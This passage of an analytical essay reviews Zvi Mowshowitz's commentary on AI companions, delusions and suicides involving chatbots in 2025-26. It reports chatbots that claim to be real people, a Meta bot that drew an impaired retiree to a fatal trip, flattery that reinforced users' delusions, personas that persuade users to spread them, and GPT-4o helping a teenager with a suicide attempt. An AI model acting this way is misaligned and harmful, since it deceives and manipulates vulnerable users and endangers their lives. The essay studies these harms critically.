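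The distinction is sound, but the public didn't benefit from this document until somebody leaked it. Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, wrote that Meta confirmed the document was authentic and, after Reuters sent questions, removed the passages allowing chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic role-play with children. A spokesman said that such conversations should never have been allowed and that Meta was revising the document. Months earlier, the Wall Street Journal had found that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual banter with users who said they were teenagers, and Meta told the paper it had since put controls in place. But its written rules still permitted romantic conversation with children in August. Mowshowitz's case for written rules is therefore stronger as a case for published ones, and he said he would have given Meta more slack if it had published its own.

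Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had declined after a stroke. He exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot Meta had created with the model Kendall Jenner. The chatbot insisted that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He set out to meet it, but fell on the way and later died of his injuries, according to Longreads. Meta's guidelines allowed chatbots to claim to be real people.

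The chatbot did not cause Wongbandue's fall, but he would have had no reason to make the journey without its invitation. He also does not seem to have been looking for a romance. In the passages Mowshowitz quoted, Wongbandue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a typo, and the bot flirted in every message after that. The chat carried an "AI" label throughout, and the case led Mowshowitz to conclude that a label is not enough.

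### Meta against xAI

xAI had released its own companions in July, inside the app for its chatbot Grok. The best known was Ani, an animated character designed to be flirtatious and possessive. Mowshowitz found the two companies' products "differently awful".

Mowshowitz thought Meta's companions were worse than xAI's Ani in whom they reached and how they appeared. Meta put its characters inside hugely popular apps that it presents as wholesome, and chats with them opened in the same Messenger window as chats with friends. Children and confused elderly people could stumble into one. Ani had its own interface in a more obscure app with an edgy reputation, and its nature was obvious from the start. Mowshowitz considered open sleaze somewhat less bad than disguised sleaze, though he still called xAI's conduct "profoundly scummy".

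Mowshowitz was too generous to xAI about children, as its age limits were no better than Meta's. In August he wrote that Grok made clear it was not for them, but his July post had quoted a tester, Near Cyan, who set the age in the app to 12 and still received sexual content. He also observed that well-known tricks could bypass Grok's "kids mode". Knox and colleagues note that the iPhone version reportedly carried a 12+ age rating when Ani came out.

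Push notifications angered Mowshowitz most. After one user tried to talk to Ani about programming and left, the app sent messages to lure him back. Mowshowitz called this "truly vile", worse than the nudity that xAI's video generator would produce on demand. The ranking follows from his larger argument, because explicit material is available in many places, while messages that draw an absent user back serve the company's measure of success at the user's expense.

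He added that he had not yet heard of a Grok companion causing serious harm. Ani was about a month old at the time, so this is weak evidence that it was safe.

### Whether a good companion could survive

Mowshowitz believes that someone could build a companion that improves people's lives. It would teach social skills, coach users through real-world friendships and romances, and ideally introduce users to one another. The company building it would have to ignore nearly every short-term incentive, including the one to give customers what they think they want, and rely on its reputation. "I think it would be very hard, but it can be done", he wrote in August, adding that this did not mean anyone would do it.

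Byrne Hobart, who writes a newsletter on finance and technology, predicted that customers would abandon such a companion for "the one who loves them just the way they are". Mowshowitz conceded that some would, but he thought others would use both, and that enough people would choose the better product if it existed, especially if social norms encouraged them to.

The surveys offer some support for his optimism. In Robb and Mann's survey, 18% of teenagers used companions to practise conversation or social skills, more than twice as many as used them romantically. Of those who had tried companions, 39% said they had practised a skill with one and then used it in real life, most often starting a conversation. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 40% of those who used any kind of AI had practised conversations or social skills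 with it. Among children who found it harder to make friends, who are the natural customers for the companion Mowshowitz describes, the share was 47%.

People who want practice may still not stay with a companion that criticizes them. The evidence here favours Hobart, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people keener to come back. The 2026 survey also found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Lonely children may turn to AI, or heavy use may make them lonelier, and a single survey cannot separate the two. Either way, unconditional acceptance would appeal strongly to many of the heaviest users.

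A company's incentives depend partly on how it makes money. Suppose a companion encourages a user to join a club, and his time with it falls from 60 hours a month to 20. A company that sells advertising loses two-thirds of the attention it had to sell, while one that charges a flat monthly fee loses nothing and spends less on computing, provided he doesn't cancel. Subscriptions remove the pressure to maximize hours but leave the company exposed to the departures Hobart predicted. Speaking to Axios about Meta, Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, said that OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from business customers, while companies that focus on consumers will keep looking for ways to make their AI spending pay off.

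The pseudonymous commentator xlr8harder was more pessimistic than Hobart. He doubted that anyone could run a companionship business "without putting people at risk of exploitation", and feared that even a companion that relieved loneliness would leave people more isolated from one another. His doubt about exploitation is compatible with Mowshowitz's claim, since a product can improve most customers' lives and still endanger a few. His fear about isolation contradicts it, and research has not settled the question. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would be with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. By that standard, a chatbot could make a lonely person happier and still do harm. Their paper proposes causes and effects for others to test, and they call most of it speculative.

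One reader of the July post thought social media had already refuted Mowshowitz, citing doomscrolling, the compulsive scrolling through upsetting content. Mowshowitz's point about network effects only partly answers this. It explains why a better social network struggles to attract people whose friends are all on the old one, a problem a new companion would not face. But a person can doomscroll alone, with a feed that has learned what holds their attention, and a companion that remembers past conversations and sends reminders can create the same kind of habit in its user.

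## Delusions, suicides and possible responses, September 2025 to 2026

By the autumn of 2025, Mowshowitz was following several harms popularly called "AI psychosis". He called the label somewhat misleading because people used it for everything from a chatbot encouraging a crank theory, or convincing someone they are always right in fights with a partner, to an actual psychotic break. In a late October post, he listed other problems alongside it: the belief that a particular chatbot has "awakened", romances with chatbots, compulsive use that cuts people off from others, and suicide.

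In *AI Craziness Notes* (September 2025), Mowshowitz passed on advice that anyone whose chatbot has endorsed their supposed scientific breakthrough should ask a second model to criticize the idea, without revealing whose it is. He warned that the second model may flatter too. The advice might help an amateur physicist, but a person in a psychotic break is unlikely to follow it. Mowshowitz also did not blame AI for every death. Sophie, the daughter of Laura Reiley, talked to ChatGPT before she died by suicide, and he thought that she died in spite of it, though it could have done more to stop her.

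### Two tests of delusional conversations

Tim Hua, an AI safety researcher, had Grok-4 play users with symptoms of psychosis in 12-message chats with eleven AI models. DeepSeek-v3 did by far the worst, and urged on a simulated user who announced a plan that would have killed him. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly sycophantic, and GPT-4o went along with users a little more than Gemini did. GPT-5 pushed back while still sounding supportive, and Claude Sonnet 4 did well.

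Mowshowitz guessed that DeepSeek was cutting corners and wouldn't take the time to fix the problem. He was probably too pessimistic. When researchers later tested five models on mental health crises, the newer DeepSeek-v3.2-exp gave very few harmful replies, though this test is not directly comparable to the earlier one.

Spiral-Bench, a second test, uses 20-turn chats and scores how far a model flatters a simulated user or reinforces delusions. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than GPT-4o on this test. Hua thought the simulated users explained the reversal. The users in his test had usually just lost a job or a marriage and were losing touch with friends and family, as real psychosis patients often do, while Mowshowitz described Spiral-Bench's as a "would-be internet crackpot". Hua tried having another model play the user, but this seemed to make no difference. He then entered messages from both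 tests on Claude's public website, and Claude responded badly to the Spiral-Bench messages but not to his own.

Mowshowitz concluded that Sonnet reinforces particular kinds of belief, while GPT-4o "reinforces anything at all". If so, the models' ranking depends on which users a tester invents. Suppose Sonnet goes along with 60% of cranks and 5% of people in distress, and GPT-4o with 35% of each. Sonnet would look slightly safer if half the simulated users were cranks (32.5% against 35%), but much more dangerous if all of them were (60% against 35%). Mowshowitz wanted a test with a wider range of situations and personalities. He also objected that Spiral-Bench counts any claim of AI consciousness as harmful. He considers it an open question whether such models are conscious in general, but worries about users who believe they have awakened one particular chatbot.

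Real users may also behave differently from either set of simulated ones. A reader of Hua's results who had studied transcripts of real cases pointed out that people being drawn into a delusion mostly type "yes" or "okay", while Hua's characters wrote several polished sentences at a time. The reader predicted that more realistic simulated users would widen the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini.

Hua had graded the models partly on how well they followed therapeutic practice, including gentle questioning that avoids direct confrontation. Eliezer Yudkowsky had a deeper objection to this. He didn't want developers to train a general model to steer people around their false beliefs without openly contradicting them, since the same model may later advise a scientist. He wanted the model to "just outright blurt out" that the user is wrong. Hua replied that a small amount of training for one type of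 user need not affect other conversations, and guessed that a lightly trained model could already do better than many cheap therapists. Mowshowitz liked the idea of bluntness but doubted that the average user would. Neither Hua's test nor Spiral-Bench can show which approach helps people more, because both use simulated users, whose condition does not get better or worse.

### Lopez's "parasitic AI"

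Adele Lopez, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued that psychosis was the wrong category for much of what people were seeing online. In her account, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, a long conversation can produce a chatbot persona that persuades its user to spread it. The user starts a website or a forum, campaigns for AI rights, or posts text that helps others "awaken" similar personas. Most of the people involved are not psychotic. Lopez found more cases among heavy users of psychedelics or cannabis, people with a previous mental illness or brain injury, and those drawn to mysticism. Sexual or romantic role-play did not predict these cases.

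This can happen without anyone intending it. If one persona asks its user to post its words elsewhere and another doesn't, people will see and copy the first more often, so over many conversations the personas that get copied most become common. Some of the text may also end up in the data that developers use to train later models. Mowshowitz found the lack of malice comforting in one way but alarming in another, because the pattern had arisen while models were still weak. He quoted Vanessa Kosoy, who had warned a decade earlier that an AI trained on human approval might produce "a hyper-efficient memetic virus". She thought the scenario now seemed a little less far-fetched, though she did not think it was literally what had happened.

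*Part Two*, a podcast episode on chatbots as cult leaders, reports that Lopez mainly blames a GPT-4o update of 27 March 2025, not the flattering one that OpenAI withdrew at the end of April. If she is right, the rollback may have left much of the cause in place, because it restored an earlier GPT-4o. She thinks the memory feature added on 10 April made things worse. Lopez found no matching posts from before January 2025, although the AI researcher Jan Kulveit saw signs of similar behaviour earlier. By September Mowshowitz thought the problem was easing, as the personas' claims grew more absurd and GPT-5 took over most conversations.

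### How often it happens

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He asked his readers whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of it, counting family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Of 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent's circle included about 150 people, for a total of 623,400, which gives one case in about 8,000 people. He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year. About a tenth of the cases involved full psychosis in someone with no earlier risk factors, so his strict estimate, which counted only those cases, was 1 in 100,000.

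Mowshowitz, one of the respondents, covered the survey in *AI #131 Part 1* (August 2025). He suspected that Alexander's readers included more such cases than the general public, but noted that they could report only the cases they knew about. If people would notice psychosis in only 50 of their 150 acquaintances, the same 77 cases imply a rate of about 1 in 2,700. Given the benefits of AI, he thought the risk acceptable at the rate Alexander estimated but much less so at 1 in 1,000, a level he feared more capable models would bring. Health statistics showed little sign of a surge. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, had found a possible rise in the use of mental health services in Britain, but its timing did not match GPT-4o's worst period, and American data showed no increase.

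That October, OpenAI published estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages, and 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thinking or planning. The first figure comes to about 560,000 people a week, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Slashdot reproduced.

Mowshowitz considered both figures too low to be useful. He wrote that 0.07% was at least ten times lower than the rate of psychosis and mania in the general population, and he compared the 0.15% with an annual rate of suicidal thoughts of around 5%. But the 0.15% is a weekly figure. If 5% of people have such thoughts in a year, and each reveals them to ChatGPT in just one week, the weekly figure would be 5% ÷ 52, or about 0.1%, which is lower than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz added that many people's suicidal thoughts persist, which would raise the expected figure, and that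 many people never mention them, which would lower it, but he estimated neither effect.

His comparison for psychosis probably has the same fault. He called the population figure an "incidence rate", which normally means new cases, but at ten times OpenAI's figure it looks more like the share of people who have the illness at some point in a year or a lifetime. If 2% of people have an episode of psychosis or mania in a year, and episodes last six weeks on average, about 0.23% would be ill in any one week. If a third of those people showed it in their messages, OpenAI would find signs in just under 0.08%.

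The figures may accurately count what users reveal, but they cannot show how many people are ill, as Mowshowitz also argued, or how many became ill because of a chatbot. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites Dr. Galynker, a suicide researcher at Mount Sinai in New York, who calls it "absurd" to rely on mentally ill people to disclose their intentions. A classifier, a separate model that reads conversations and flags those of a given kind, can use only what users disclose.

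Psychiatrists have mostly described chatbots as worsening an existing illness. Keith Sakata, the psychiatrist interviewed in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, wants doctors to ask about AI use "the way we ask about alcohol or sleep". In one published case, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her, "You're not crazy." She was also short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which might have contributed, so the causes are hard to separate.

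This fits the view Mowshowitz took from Alexander, that a flattering chatbot moves people some distance along a spectrum from eccentricity to psychosis. As the user's messages get stranger, so do the replies, which push the user further. Clinical proposals from 2026 try to interrupt that loop. According to Belshaw's *On 'AI psychosis'*, Keshavan and colleagues suggested in *World Psychiatry* that developers use language filters to detect long, circular conversations and have models refuse to role-play delusions.

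### Adam Raine and the dispute with Ben Recht

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August. According to Fortune (2025), they blamed the model's humanlike manner and sycophancy, and alleged that it had given him instructions, helped him write a note and advised him to hide an earlier attempt from them.

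Mowshowitz judged ChatGPT's conduct more harshly than he had the chatbot's in Sewell Setzer's case. ChatGPT had urged Raine many times to reach out to other people, but it had also helped him with what was clearly a real attempt. OpenAI "definitely screwed up big time here", Mowshowitz wrote in August. He was unsure that the company should lose in court but thought it should probably at least have to pay a settlement, and in September he wrote that it "should have to answer for what happened". He had less sympathy for the changes the parents asked the court to impose. *LLMs and mental health* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) describes the demand as requiring OpenAI to guarantee ChatGPT's safety to families or take GPT-4o off the market. Mowshowitz saw no need for a new law, since ordinary liability suits exist to deal with such failures.

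Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a simpler safeguard, that chatbots end any conversation about suicide. Mowshowitz had feared since 2024 that such a rule would be adopted to avoid blame, and he now explained his objections more fully. He wrote that most such conversations begin with the chatbot repeatedly urging the user to seek help, and that many of the users had already asked other people for help without getting it, or felt unsafe talking to anyone. He would be "very surprised" if these conversations with chatbots made things worse on balance. The rule would also do nothing for people who have delusions but are not suicidal, and he thought those cases were most of the problem.

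He gave no figures for the balance of good and harm, and Recht's critics and supporters both lack good evidence. Paeth, Davis and colleagues, who study how chatbots should respond to signs of suicide risk, note that few studies have managed to adapt clinical guidelines to chatbots. The Raine case also exposes a weakness in Mowshowitz's alternative. GPT-4o scored perfectly on avoiding help with self-harm in OpenAI's published safety tests, yet it failed over a long series of conversations. Keeping a suicidal user talking is a good policy only if the model stays reliable for as long as the user keeps coming back. Recht's rule requires much less of the model, although a model that no longer detects the danger may also fail to end the conversation.

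A third option would be for the chatbot to keep talking while bringing in a person. Mowshowitz quoted a child psychiatrist, Bradley Stein, from the New York Times, who thought chatbots could help children a great deal but were "really stupid" at knowing when to pass someone on to an expert. Adler wanted companies to have trained support staff on call, a proposal Mowshowitz listed in October. Staff who joined a chat with the user's agreement would not break Mowshowitz's rule against reporting users, but they could do little for a user who refused.

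Recht had also accused people who warn of AI catastrophe of neglecting present harms. Mowshowitz answered that many of the loudest voices on AI psychosis were the same people, himself included, and that work on either problem helps with the other. He said there was "no tradeoff", but in the same sentence he complained that OpenAI had given near-term safety far too large a share of its attention. That complaint makes sense only if attention to one problem can reduce attention to the other.

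### What OpenAI's new scores measured

In October OpenAI extended its Model Spec to cover signs of delusion and mania, along with emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot that displaces other people or harms the user. Under the guidance, the model should acknowledge feelings without endorsing false beliefs and support users' ties to other people. OpenAI also updated GPT-5 and reported that, in automated tests of difficult conversations, the share of replies that complied with its guidance rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance, and from 27% to 92% on psychosis, mania and similar conditions.

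Mowshowitz called the changes "clearly progress" but doubted that the scores meant much. A reply counts as compliant if it follows OpenAI's rules, and he suspected that rules based on professional best practice serve partly to protect the company. Many of the new replies would also come after some of the damage was done. He wanted to compare the old and new answers, but OpenAI's examples showed only the new ones, which he found sound at the core but full of corporate language.

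He suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on the test, or on something very like it, because the score jumped from 27% to 92%. Clinicians' assessments give him some support. On the automated test, bad replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, but clinicians who compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's found only 39% fewer undesirable ones. On emotional reliance, they saw a drop of 42%, against 94% on the automated test. The gap could also have a more innocent explanation. If OpenAI built its test from conversations that the old model handled badly, the new one would appear to improve enormously even without training on them. Either way, the clinicians' figures are the safer guide to how much the replies improved.

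Garcia and colleagues argue that psychiatric patients can misread what a well-trained model tells them, so even a good reply may not have the intended effect. A test that grades only the reply would not detect such misreadings.

### Anthropic's instructions against attachment

That same month, Anthropic let Claude remember past conversations and added instructions to guard against dependence. The company told Claude to keep a "professional emotional distance", to avoid mirroring users' emotions and to take particular care that users did not become attached to it, since it "can only serve as an AI assistant". Anthropic also told Claude to watch for signs of dependence, such as a user saying that talking to it helps.

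Mowshowitz said the claim about what Claude can be was simply false, and he thought the instructions would spoil many harmless conversations. He saw the remark about talking as close to a sign of health, because users in real trouble would probably not put it that way. He also worried about how the model would be affected by having to follow instructions it could recognize as harmful and inconsistent with its other goals. He praised another memory rule, under which Claude ignores any stored preference for excessive praise or against criticism.

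If Anthropic really had to worry about attachment, Mowshowitz wanted it to use a classifier. The company already ran one to look for conversations about biological weapons, and could extend it to unhealthy relationships without changing how Claude spoke to everyone else. But he did not explain what should happen once the classifier flagged someone, and ending the chat would resemble the policy he had rejected for suicidal users. In the same post he argued that OpenAI's tools were probably missing most cases of psychosis and suicidal thinking. Attachment may be even harder to detect, because it can look much like ordinary friendliness.

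One of his readers feared that training humanlike models to avoid attachment to the only people they deal with was "a recipe to breed sociopaths". The reader accepted that a professional therapist should avoid such attachment, but added that for some isolated users a chatbot might be the one relationship from which they could build others. Another reader suspected that Anthropic was acting out of legal caution while the Character.AI lawsuits were unresolved, and wanted uniform liability rules for AI models.

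Mowshowitz believed the danger hardly existed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it was among the least sycophantic models, its conversations had a length limit and Anthropic's customers were unlike OpenAI's, though he said insiders might know better. Anthropic later found that Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships, which weakens his first reason, at least for the users most likely to become attached.

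### The lawsuits of November 2025 and the end of GPT-4o

On 6 November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Fortune (2025) reported that the suits alleged ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), one of the two groups, said the model had isolated people from their human relationships. Mowshowitz discussed the suits and the model's future in his post *AI Craziness: Additional Suicide Lawsuits and The Fate of GPT-4o*.

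The claim about people with no earlier problems is plausible even on Alexander's strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year, which would mean about 8,000 such cases a year among 800 million users. That does not establish what happened to any of these plaintiffs. The allegation about internal warnings could matter more in court, because a document showing that staff had identified dangerous sycophancy before the original launch would be much stronger evidence of carelessness than the testers' vague unease about the April 2025 update.

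Keegan reports in *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control* that by February 2026 a California judge had combined thirteen suits against OpenAI into one case. Keegan also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI retired GPT-4o because it could not contain the model's potential for harm. In April, Psychiatric Times (2026) noted that lawyers were advertising for more clients. Mowshowitz's confidence in ordinary liability law depends on some of these cases producing a judgment or a change in behaviour. A settlement like Character.AI's can compensate a family without determining whether the chatbot caused the harm.

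When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o that February, Mowshowitz said that the few people still using it were very vocal. Some of them were trying to move their GPT-4o personas to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He wrote that this doesn't work and is a bad idea, and that Opus 4.6 strongly resists it. The attempts weakened his argument from the previous October, because some of OpenAI's most attached customers were moving to Anthropic.
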